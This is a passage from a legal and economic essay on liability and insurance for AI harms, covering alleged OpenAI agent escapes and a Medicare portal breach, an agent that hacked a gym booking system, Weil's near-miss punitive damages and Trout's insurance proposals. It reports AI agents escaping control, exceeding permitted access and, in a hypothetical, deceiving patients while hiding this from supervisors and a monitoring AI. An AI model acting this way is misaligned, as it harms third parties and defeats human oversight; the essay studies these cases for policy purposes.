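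OpenAI answers that California has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. This may help it argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents, but *The T.J. Hooper* established that following common industry practice is not a complete defence.

A later incident may help the plaintiffs more. On September 20, an agent allegedly escaped again. California says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for two hours until people intervened. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If OpenAI denies that a faster shutdown was feasible, the plaintiffs could use this to show that it was, as with the change to Grok in St. Clair's case.

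### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Better security at the portal might have stopped the agent, but OpenAI could again have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. It could also have shortened the delay by finding and reporting the breach sooner.

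The Australian government could sue OpenAI for its costs, though damages would be small if the effects were minor. To recover anything for the delay, the government would have to prove that it could have avoided some loss if it had learned of the breach in June. Patients could sue too if the agent exposed their records. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy without proving damage, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. Patients would therefore need to know what OpenAI understood about its agents' behaviour at the time. Independent researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on a software registry in May, but that doesn't show that the company knew about the attack by June.

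In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that national liability rules are poorly suited to AI harms that cross borders. The border is a smaller problem here than in many cases, because the defendant's identity and location are known. California courts generally enforce foreign judgments that award compensation, but not foreign fines. An Australian victim could therefore collect damages in California more easily than an Australian regulator could collect a penalty.

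### The full fitness class

An Australian man asked his AI agent to get him into a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class, according to Axios.

The user could have told the agent not to break any rules, but most people wouldn't think of it. If a million users each spent ten seconds a day adding such a warning, it would take them about 2,800 hours a day in total. The developer could probably prevent the harm with less effort than its users could, by training the agent once to respect other people's bookings and ask before doing anything unusual.

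The person who lost her place could complain to the gym under her membership contract. She or the booking company could also try to sue the user or the developer. The case against the user would depend on whether he asked the agent to take a place if one opened up, which is harmless, or told it to get in by any means. The conversation would show which he did, but only the user and the developer are likely to have a copy.

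In practice nobody would sue over a place in a fitness class. If the class cost $30, a developer whose agents did this 100,000 times would cause $3 million of harm and might pay for none of it. Some victims would never learn that an agent was involved, because they would see only a cancelled booking. Regulators or class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many victims, would work better for harms this small.

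### An open model that a stranger has altered

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. A stranger retrains it to remove its safeguards and posts the result online, and a criminal uses that version to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

The criminal and the stranger could easily have prevented the harm, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter people who can't be found. Courts can reach the hospital, which could have kept better backups, and the developer, which could have been more careful about what it published. The developer had to act before release because it can't recall the weights. It could have tested how easily people could remove the safeguards and left the most dangerous abilities out of the published version. Leaving them out could be a serious loss, because honest users would lose those abilities too.

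The hospital could sue the developer for negligence, but it might never learn which model the criminal used. If it did, the developer could argue that the criminal would otherwise have used one of, say, five similar open models. A court should be wary of this argument, because if all the developers could use it, none would be liable even though together they had made the attack easy.

The hospital would have less trouble proving foreseeability, since developers know that people remove safeguards from open models. But under *Robinson*, knowing about an alteration doesn't always make the original maker liable. The ARCH Act's rule on published weights would not help the hospital either, because the attack is far below the bill's threshold.

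Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, describes a proposed class action on behalf of people whose childhood photos were turned into sexual images with Grok or with apps built on Stability AI's models. This may be the closest real case to the example, because the app makers stand between Stability AI and the victims as the stranger does there. Tran gives a more ordinary case, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model and the chatbot gives false advice. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

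### Two proposals for agents

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would extend the federal hacking law to people who build and run AI agents, according to MeriTalk:

| Defendant | When it would be liable |
|---|---|
| Developer | It knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |
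| Operator | It knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking |

The bill would largely solve the problem of intent in a case like Hugging Face's. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, so it could hardly deny knowing about them. The dispute would be about its safeguards.

The bill would hold developers to a standard close to ordinary negligence in criminal cases as well as lawsuits. Murphy says executives could go to prison, but serious crimes usually require more than carelessness. Congress could keep the lower standard for compensation and require recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, for prison sentences.

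The operator's standard needs clearer wording, because a court can't examine an agent's state of mind for recklessness. Hawley's own explanation, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, makes more sense, since he says that users would be liable when they deploy an agent recklessly. The man who wanted a place in the fitness class would then owe nothing if he had no reason to expect a break-in, but he might be liable if his agent had broken in before.

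*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill. Like the AI LEAD Act, it has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, is at an earlier stage. She released it on October 7 as a discussion draft, which lawmakers use to collect comments before introducing a bill. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. This could help people such as the displaced gym member, who had no agreement with the developer. But many harms from agents are purely financial, and the bill will do little for these victims unless the final version clearly covers such losses.

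### Evidence that only the developer has

In most of these cases, the developer holds the records that would show what its agent did and what the company knew. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports. If an attorney general struggles to get the evidence, an ordinary victim has little chance of getting it before filing a lawsuit.

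American courts can order each side to hand over relevant documents, but usually only after the victim has described a plausible claim. The documents must also still exist, which is why the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. If it deliberately destroys some, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company.

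Congress could require companies to create and keep such records before anyone threatens to sue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes another House bill, which is meant to make it easier to identify agents and the people behind them.

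These records are especially important for agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents often work too fast for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A log may therefore be the only account of what an agent did.

The EU's new presumptions help victims when a company withholds evidence. Lior argues that courts can often manage without the technical evidence altogether: they "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". Her example of the self-driving car that runs a red light follows an old rule, which courts developed after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863). A court can infer carelessness if three conditions hold:

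- such accidents don't ordinarily happen when people take care;
- the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident;
- the victim was not to blame.

OpenAI clearly controlled the test from which its agents escaped. It is harder to show that such an escape wouldn't ordinarily happen without negligence, because courts have much more experience with accidents like falling barrels than with escaping AI agents. If every major developer has had similar incidents, as OpenAI says, then either careful companies have them too or the whole industry is careless. The inference of negligence will become stronger if some developers learn to prevent escapes and others don't.

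Lior's approach also works less well when several companies share control. The patient whose operation was cancelled could show that someone had been careless, but not who. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) might help her. A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's supreme court let him rely on the inference of carelessness against all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him, so each had to explain what had happened. A similar rule for AI would give the developer, the software company and the clinic a reason to produce their records. It should apply only to defendants who had some control, or victims could force innocent suppliers to pay.

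### Contracts that move the cost

Companies can also decide among themselves who will pay. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. If the software company had promised to indemnify the developer, the developer could recover its $60,000 from the software company. The software company would pay $80,000 in total, although the jury assigned it only 20 percent of the fault.

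Indemnities can improve safety if they put the cost on whoever can best prevent the harm. The software company could reasonably promise to cover accidents caused by removing the approval step. A promise to cover faults in the model's training makes less sense, because the company can't inspect or correct them.

Some developers' standard terms don't reflect this difference. Meta's commercial terms, which took effect on October 30, 2026, make business customers entirely responsible for AI errors. Customers accept the terms by continuing to use Meta's products and cannot negotiate them, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. The business site Under30CEO's *AI Liability*, which relies on other outlets' reporting, adds that customers must pay Meta's losses and legal fees from claims over its business agents. A small shop could therefore owe Meta money because Meta's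 agent misled one of the shop's customers.

Public criticism can sometimes change such terms. On November 10, OpenAI published terms for a new business service that appeared to make companies give up some unrelated legal claims against it. It narrowed the terms eight days later, after a reporter asked about them, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. But few contracts get this much attention, and the law professor Nancy Kim (2026) expects terms that companies write on their own to be the most common way of regulating agents for now.

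An indemnity doesn't take away the victim's right to sue. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, points out that contracts between businesses don't bind consumers or regulators. The patient could still collect from the developer, and if the software company went bankrupt, its promise to reimburse the developer would be worth little. The greater danger is to safety, because a developer that expects its customers to pay has less reason to correct its model.

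The ARCH Act would cancel clauses that make other companies cover a developer's liability, and the AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would void unreasonable limits on liability. A narrower rule could cancel clauses that cover a developer's own carelessness but allow those that cover changes the customer made. Small companies would then pay for the risks they chose, and the developer would still pay for those only it could reduce.

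## Harms too large for a company to pay

Contracts can move the cost of an accident from one company to another, but they can't cover the full cost when the harm exceeds everything those companies own. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects safety. People are judgment-proof if they can't pay in full what a court orders, and Shavell pointed out that companies can be too.

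### Why bankruptcy weakens deterrence

Suppose a developer's new model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, it expects to pay 0.2 percent of $50 billion, or $100 million. It therefore acts as if the risk were a twentieth of its real size, even under strict liability with courts that never make mistakes.

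A precaution that costs $200 million and halves the chance of the catastrophe would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. The developer gains even less from limiting the size of a catastrophe. Containing the damage to $100 billion would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm and save the developer nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

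Negligence works slightly better here than strict liability. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so the precaution saves it the whole $100 million instead of half. That still isn't enough to pay for a $200 million precaution, but it would pay for an $80 million one.

Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents for the judgment-proof effect. One of his sources, Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), examines a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas companies to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. After the requirement took effect, small companies' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

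### Whether the largest developers can pay

In 2025, Trout asked which AI companies could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. He had little doubt that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but thought many startups would go bankrupt. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. It ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A $20 billion bill would be about 1 percent of that.

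A company with a market value above $1 trillion may still be unable to pay a $1 trillion bill, because most of that value is investors' expectation of future profits rather than money it can hand to victims. A catastrophe would drive away customers and probably lead governments to restrict the company, so it would have to raise money by selling shares at a lower price. If its value fell by 90 percent, from $1.75 trillion to $175 billion, victims could collect at most 17.5 percent of their losses.

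The fall in value would still hurt the owners even if the money never reached the victims. If a $1.75 trillion company has a 0.2 percent chance of losing all its value, its shareholders' expected loss is $3.5 billion. That is more than the $2 billion of expected harm, so they have good reason to want the catastrophe prevented. Trout similarly criticises the simple model for ignoring future profits, and concludes that judgment-proofness is not the AI industry's main problem. He worries more about the race for customers and about founders' overconfidence.

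He is probably right about accidents in the tens of billions of dollars at the richest companies. But once the owners have lost everything, further harm costs them nothing. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm would be $10 trillion, and a 0.2 percent chance of it would have an expected cost of $20 billion. The owners' expected loss would still be $3.5 billion, or less if they expected the government to rescue a company it considered vital to the economy or national security. A developer worth $5 billion has much less to lose, and might expect to fail anyway unless it releases its model before its rivals do.

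### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for catastrophic risks when smaller accidents reveal them. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug and can't find enough willing patients. It deceives or pressures people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. Some patients become seriously ill and sue.

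The company can afford to compensate the people harmed in the clinical trial. But the system was willing to deceive people to reach a goal, and its developers could not have been confident that it would do so only in a clinical trial. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. Weil would therefore add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe that the developers risked.

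Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Total compensation is $10 million, and the expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion. Each patient would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

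S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company made its decision.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that is small enough for the company to pay for.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is related to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
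- EA is the average of this measure over all the harms that the company can pay for.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP / CT is 1/100, and all the injuries are of the same kind, so EP / EA is 1. The formula gives $20 million.

The last fraction shifts punitive damages toward the most alarming failures. Suppose instead that the system deceived 50 of the patients and gave the other 50 a wrong dose through an arithmetic mistake. If EP is 0.9 for deception and 0.1 for arithmetic, the average is 0.5. Each deceived patient would receive $36 million in punitive damages, and each of the others would receive $4 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer has nine times as much reason to prevent a deception as an arithmetic mistake.

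### Expected harm or actual harm

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but later in the same post he writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has "actually done". These amounts can be very different. If the clinical trial accident had a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected harm to patients was $1 million, but the actual harm was $10 million.

With $1 million in the formula, the 100 patients together receive $20 billion. The developer faces a 10 percent chance of paying this, so it expects to pay $2 billion, the same as the expected catastrophic harm. With $10 million in the formula, the patients receive $2 billion and the developer expects to pay only $200 million. The table repeats the calculation for other chances, leaving out the small sums for compensation:

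| Chance of the near miss | Award if CT is expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Award if CT is actual harm | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $200 billion | $2 billion if it can pay in full | $2 billion | $20 million |

Juries should use expected harm, because only then does the remedy do what Weil wants. This choice matters a great deal for rare accidents, but little for a chatbot with millions of users, whose small harms happen at a fairly steady rate. It also means jurors must estimate how likely the near miss was.

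The remedy stops working in the last row because a developer that can pay only $50 billion can't pay $200 billion. Its expected payment is 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million. Weil accepts that the largest catastrophe the remedy can cover is the most the company can pay multiplied by the number of near misses expected for each catastrophe. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the remedy could make the developer in the example take account of a $50 trillion harm. With 10, the limit is $500 billion, so the $1 trillion catastrophe is too large.

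### The constitutional limit

American courts might not allow awards of this size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1, and if the near miss had a 10 percent chance of happening, the correct ratio would be 2,000 to 1. At 9 to 1, the patients would share $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the expected catastrophic harm.

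Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios of punitive damages to compensation. The most helpful is probably *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and almost all the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on such people.

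Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that plaintiffs could rarely prove either against an AI developer. He replies that this requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, since a merely careless company can also expect to pay too little. State courts or legislatures could drop it. That is a good answer on recklessness, but neither can override the Supreme Court on due process. Unless the Court changes its position, the Constitution probably rules out punitive damages as large as Weil needs. A legislature might have more success with a fine paid to the state. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but courts usually defer more to legislatures on fines.

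### What a jury would have to estimate

If the jury in the clinical trial case put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Few experts could tell those two chances apart. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries' estimates to vary so much that companies might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering.

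Weil suggests breaking the estimate into parts. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is able to cause it, and another the chance that it would do so if able. If these are 2 percent and 10 percent, the chance of a catastrophe by that route is 0.2 percent. Adding up the chances for all the routes that experts have examined gives a minimum, since there may be others.

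Weil also argues that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. But a regulator deciding whether to require a $20 million test only has to know that the test is worth more than $20 million, while the size of an award depends on the estimate. The jury's advantage is also limited, because Weil's rules require it to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known beforehand. Experts can use the failure to decide which dangers to investigate, but the jury can't use it to raise the estimated chance of catastrophe.

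### Catastrophes without a warning

Near misses may be rare, or a developer may make them rare without making its systems much safer. The formula partly addresses this problem. If the developer halves the expected injuries to patients but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, CT also halves and each remaining victim receives twice as much in punitive damages, so the developer saves nothing on them.

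The protection fails once the awards exceed what the developer can pay. When the developer with $50 billion cuts the chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 1 percent, its expected payment falls from $2 billion to $500 million, even if a catastrophe is as likely as before. If it eliminates near misses, it pays nothing. This incentive is dangerous because training a system not to deceive people in ways they notice might instead teach it to deceive them without being noticed.

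Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but he accepts that other policies would be necessary if warnings proved rare. Warnings have been common so far, if California is right about how often OpenAI lost control of its agents. But a court can also award punitive damages only if someone sues, and Hugging Face hasn't.

### Making developers buy insurance

With compulsory insurance, the developer pays every year whether or not anything goes wrong, so the charge doesn't depend on near misses. Weil wants lawmakers to require liability insurance that increases with a system's dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an insurer or persuade investors to put up the money would not be allowed to release the system. He sees insurance as a supplement to punitive damages. The talk that Harvard College (2026) announced for February combined both with strict liability.

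Whether insurance makes a developer more careful depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose a startup can pay only $2 billion, and each year its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. A precaution costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. In millions of dollars a year, and leaving out the insurer's profit and expenses:

| Situation | Startup's cost without the precaution | Startup's cost with the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
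|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 20 | 70 | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that follows the risk | 200 | 160 | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | 200 | 260 | No |

In the second case, the insurer checks that the startup has taken the precaution and cuts the premium from $200 million to $100 million. In the third, it can't check, so the startup would pay for the precaution and get nothing back. Without insurance, the precaution would have saved it $10 million in expected damages. Shavell (2005) also concludes, in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

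Even a crude premium makes a company take account of risk when deciding whether to release a model. A startup that must pay $200 million a year will release the model only if it expects to earn more than that. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company until it takes particular precautions, as many cyber insurers do with customers who log in using only a password. They could require AI companies to protect against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads.

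A government could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for an accident. This would keep the company's own money at risk, but it would also shut out most startups, including careful ones. Shavell notes that either requirement can keep out companies whose activities would do more good than harm.

### When insurance has made people safer

Trout reviewed cases from many industries and found that insurance reduced risk in some but not others. American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average and became 30 percent safer. Insurance against large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, generally seems to have reduced them. For small, frequent pollution, insurance had little benefit and sometimes made things worse.

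In the worst cases, insurers helped customers avoid liability without reducing harm. Insurers coached employers more on avoiding discrimination suits than on preventing discrimination. After cyberattacks, lawyers hired by insurers kept damaging findings out of written reports, which made it harder to learn from the attacks. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best with strict liability, where a company can't avoid paying by looking careful.

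Nuclear power is his main example of success. Insurers' engineers inspect American plants and charge more for the ones they think less safe. A 1981 study of premiums found that insurers expected about one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000 years. Later accident data showed that the insurers' estimate was closer. But insurers were already covering the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979. The industry's own safety institute, which many people credit with raising standards, was created after that accident. Plant owners now have to join it to buy cover from an insurer they jointly own.

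Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't imagined. Before September 11, 2001, they usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterward many excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout points out that governments and markets didn't foresee the attacks either. But the insurers' record is a bad sign for insuring AI, because AI's worst failures may also be ones that nobody has thought of.

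He concludes that the details of a legal requirement matter a great deal:

| | Requirement Trout expects to do little | Requirement he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions for weapons or critical infrastructure |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | At least $2 billion |
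| May a company insure itself through its own subsidiary? | Yes | No |

Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and would refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, as if insurers expected to pay in full once a decade. He proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry offer cover jointly if the developers don't. Developers that share each other's losses have good reason to inspect each other and pay for safety research together, which would reduce the free-rider problem.

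Trout's proposal wouldn't obviously benefit the AI insurer that employs him, since he expects the new mutual or joint insurer to have a monopoly. The proposal's main weakness is that the cover is too small. A payout of $2 billion is 0.2 percent of a $1 trillion harm, and an insurer that has already paid $2 billion loses nothing more if the harm grows. Trout's requirement would reduce the largest risks only if the precautions that prevent a $2 billion accident also prevent a far larger one. Weil's near-miss damages depend on the same assumption.

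### What insurers cover now

Insurers are starting to separate AI from other risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced optional clauses, available from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drawn up a much broader exclusion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that many losses fall under older policies that neither promise to cover AI nor exclude it.

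Other companies now sell policies made for AI. Munich Re has insured businesses since 2018 against models that become less accurate over time. Armilla's policy, launched in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, covers false statements by models and other AI failures. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began covering AI agents in July 2025. Coalition, a cyber insurer, helps customers respond to deepfakes. Leung and colleagues relied on what insurers say publicly, so their map may overstate what these policies would pay.

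The exclusions worsen the judgment-proof problem for ordinary accidents. A small software company that gives an AI agent control of a clinic's appointments might once have relied on its general policy if a patient was hurt. If its insurer adds the exclusion and the company buys no other coverage, a $5 million claim could bankrupt it, and the patient's full compensation might then depend on whether the developer was also liable.

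Insurers' greatest difficulty is that many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a total loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $100 million, in most years. If all the losses come from one flaw in one model, the insurer has a 99 percent chance each year of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. The average is the same, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer. Leung and colleagues consider this the one truly new problem in insuring AI.

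Insurers usually enter a new market with small policies and expand as they learn from claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that this won't work for AI agents because the technology changes too quickly for records of past losses to keep up. It also reports that more than 90 percent of business leaders want insurance designed for advanced AI.

### The nuclear model

Governments met a similar problem in the 1950s, when American power companies wouldn't build nuclear plants because they couldn't buy enough insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act (1957), which now pays for accidents in layers:

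- The plant's operator buys about $500 million of cover from a group of private insurers.
- If the harm is greater, the operators of all the country's reactors share the further cost after the accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts this layer at about $13 billion. The limit that regulators set in 2023, $158 million per reactor, would make it about $15 billion for some 95 reactors.
- Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides how to help the victims.

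*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Several European countries use a layered system of nuclear compensation under the Paris Convention. Tran gives the minimum amounts as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country where the plant is located and €300 million from the member countries together. He also raises the objection that state backing lets an industry keep its profits while the public bears its losses.

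*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the liability model used for nuclear power to AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else in the supply chain would be. The law would require the developer to carry insurance and would cap its liability. Because insurers would have only one company to insure for each accident, they could offer it more cover, and victims would know whom to sue.

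Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers careless, because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay. Japan's experience supports him. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the state had to finance the compensation and took control of the operator. The government later expected the accident to cost about $190 billion. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful. A cap would also keep insurance affordable for a technology with large benefits to the public.

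His argument has weakened as AI companies have grown. He wanted the cap to be well above what a developer could pay. A cap of $200 billion would have met that condition for any AI startup in 2024, but it might be well below what a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay. If such a company could pay for a $1 trillion harm in full, the cap would cut its expected payment from $2 billion to $400 million.

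Weil objects to the cap on principle. He thinks it makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes, because it removes the developer's responsibility for the harms that matter most. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can require it even if the operator has little to lose. They don't yet know how to make much more capable AI systems safe, so Weil wants developers to keep their full incentive to prevent harm.

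Weil's objection is convincing for the richest developers. But a $200 billion cap has no effect on a startup that would go bankrupt at $2 billion, so only the insurance requirement would affect it.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already insure the public against catastrophes without charging for it, since they can hardly refuse to help the victims. In his other 2024 paper, Trout proposes charging AI developers for this protection. Any developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on that run's risk. For a run with a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the fee would be $2 billion.

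That is the same amount as Weil's punitive damages, but the developer would pay it in advance. The government wouldn't need to wait for a near miss, prove recklessness or satisfy *State Farm*. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, no insurance could pay out, so the fee would act only as a tax on the risk.

The fee would make people safer only if it closely tracked the risk. When the American government insured nuclear plants directly, it based each plant's fee on its maximum power output. Trout points out that operators could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

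To measure the risk, he would survey experts, including the developers' own, and pay them more for answers that prove more common than the experts predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a model has more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing a certain disaster, and what share of the other experts will say yes. If 40 percent say yes but the average prediction was 25 percent, those who said yes earn a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so an honest answer usually has the best chance of earning a bonus.

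Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk of their own models, since a lower estimate could save them far more than the bonus. Trout suggests ignoring a company's answers when setting its own fee and making sure most respondents are independent. But a company could then exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models to raise their fees. The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, and it can't correct a mistake that most experts share.

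Trout would use some of the revenue to match what developers spend on safety research, giving the most to projects with many backers. Under his formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards research that several rivals would use. But there are so few developers that four of them could easily agree to support each other's favourite projects and collect $12 million of public money for each.

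## Limits on liability and the effect on innovation

Damages, insurance premiums and risk fees make AI more expensive to develop. They are meant to discourage models that would do more harm than good, but they can also stop useful ones. Developers cite this danger when they ask lawmakers to limit their liability.

### Benefits that developers don't capture

The main objection to strict liability is that a developer keeps only part of the value it creates. Users often gain much more from a model than they pay for it, and others gain too if, for example, it helps a scientist find a new drug. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that companies kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. A developer that keeps a small share of the benefits but pays for all the harm will give up some models that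 would benefit society overall.

Suppose two models each earn their developer $100 million, cost $80 million to develop and bring other people $50 million in benefits. One is a tutor that will cause $30 million of expected harm even if its developer takes reasonable care. The other is an agent that runs companies' computer systems and will cause $90 million. In millions of dollars:

| | Tutor | Agent |
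|---|---|---|
| Gain to society | 40 | −20 |
| Developer's gain under negligence | 20 | 20 |
| Developer's gain under strict liability | −10 | −70 |
| Developer's gain under strict liability with a $50 million subsidy | 40 | −20 |

Strict liability stops both models, so society loses the tutor. Negligence allows both, for a total gain of $20 million. In this example the objection is right, and negligence is the better rule. The legal scholar Keith Hylton defends a general version of the argument in *A Missing Markets Theory of Tort Law* (1996). He thinks strict liability suits activities that harm outsiders much more than they benefit them, and that negligence is better when the harm and benefit are closer in size.

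Shavell replies that the government should keep strict liability and pay developers separately for the benefits to others. It wouldn't need to measure those benefits exactly, since any subsidy between $10 million and $70 million would lead to the right decision on both models. Exempting developers from liability is also a subsidy, but a badly designed one, because it is worth $90 million to the agent's developer and $30 million to the tutor's, although the two models benefit other people equally. Developers have to pay for electricity even when their models help others, and it would be strange not to make them pay for the harm their models do to others.

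The weakness of this reply is political. A legislature might adopt strict liability and never pass the subsidy.

The objection is a much weaker argument for removing liability for negligence, because a careful developer already pays no damages if courts judge its care correctly. If a $5 million precaution would prevent $20 million in harm from the tutor, the developer should take it no matter how useful the tutor is.

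### Uncertain rules, small companies and foreign rivals

Investors also dislike costs they can't predict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of an American technology trade group, wants a consistent national standard. Schruers argued that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most and might lead some services to leave a state.

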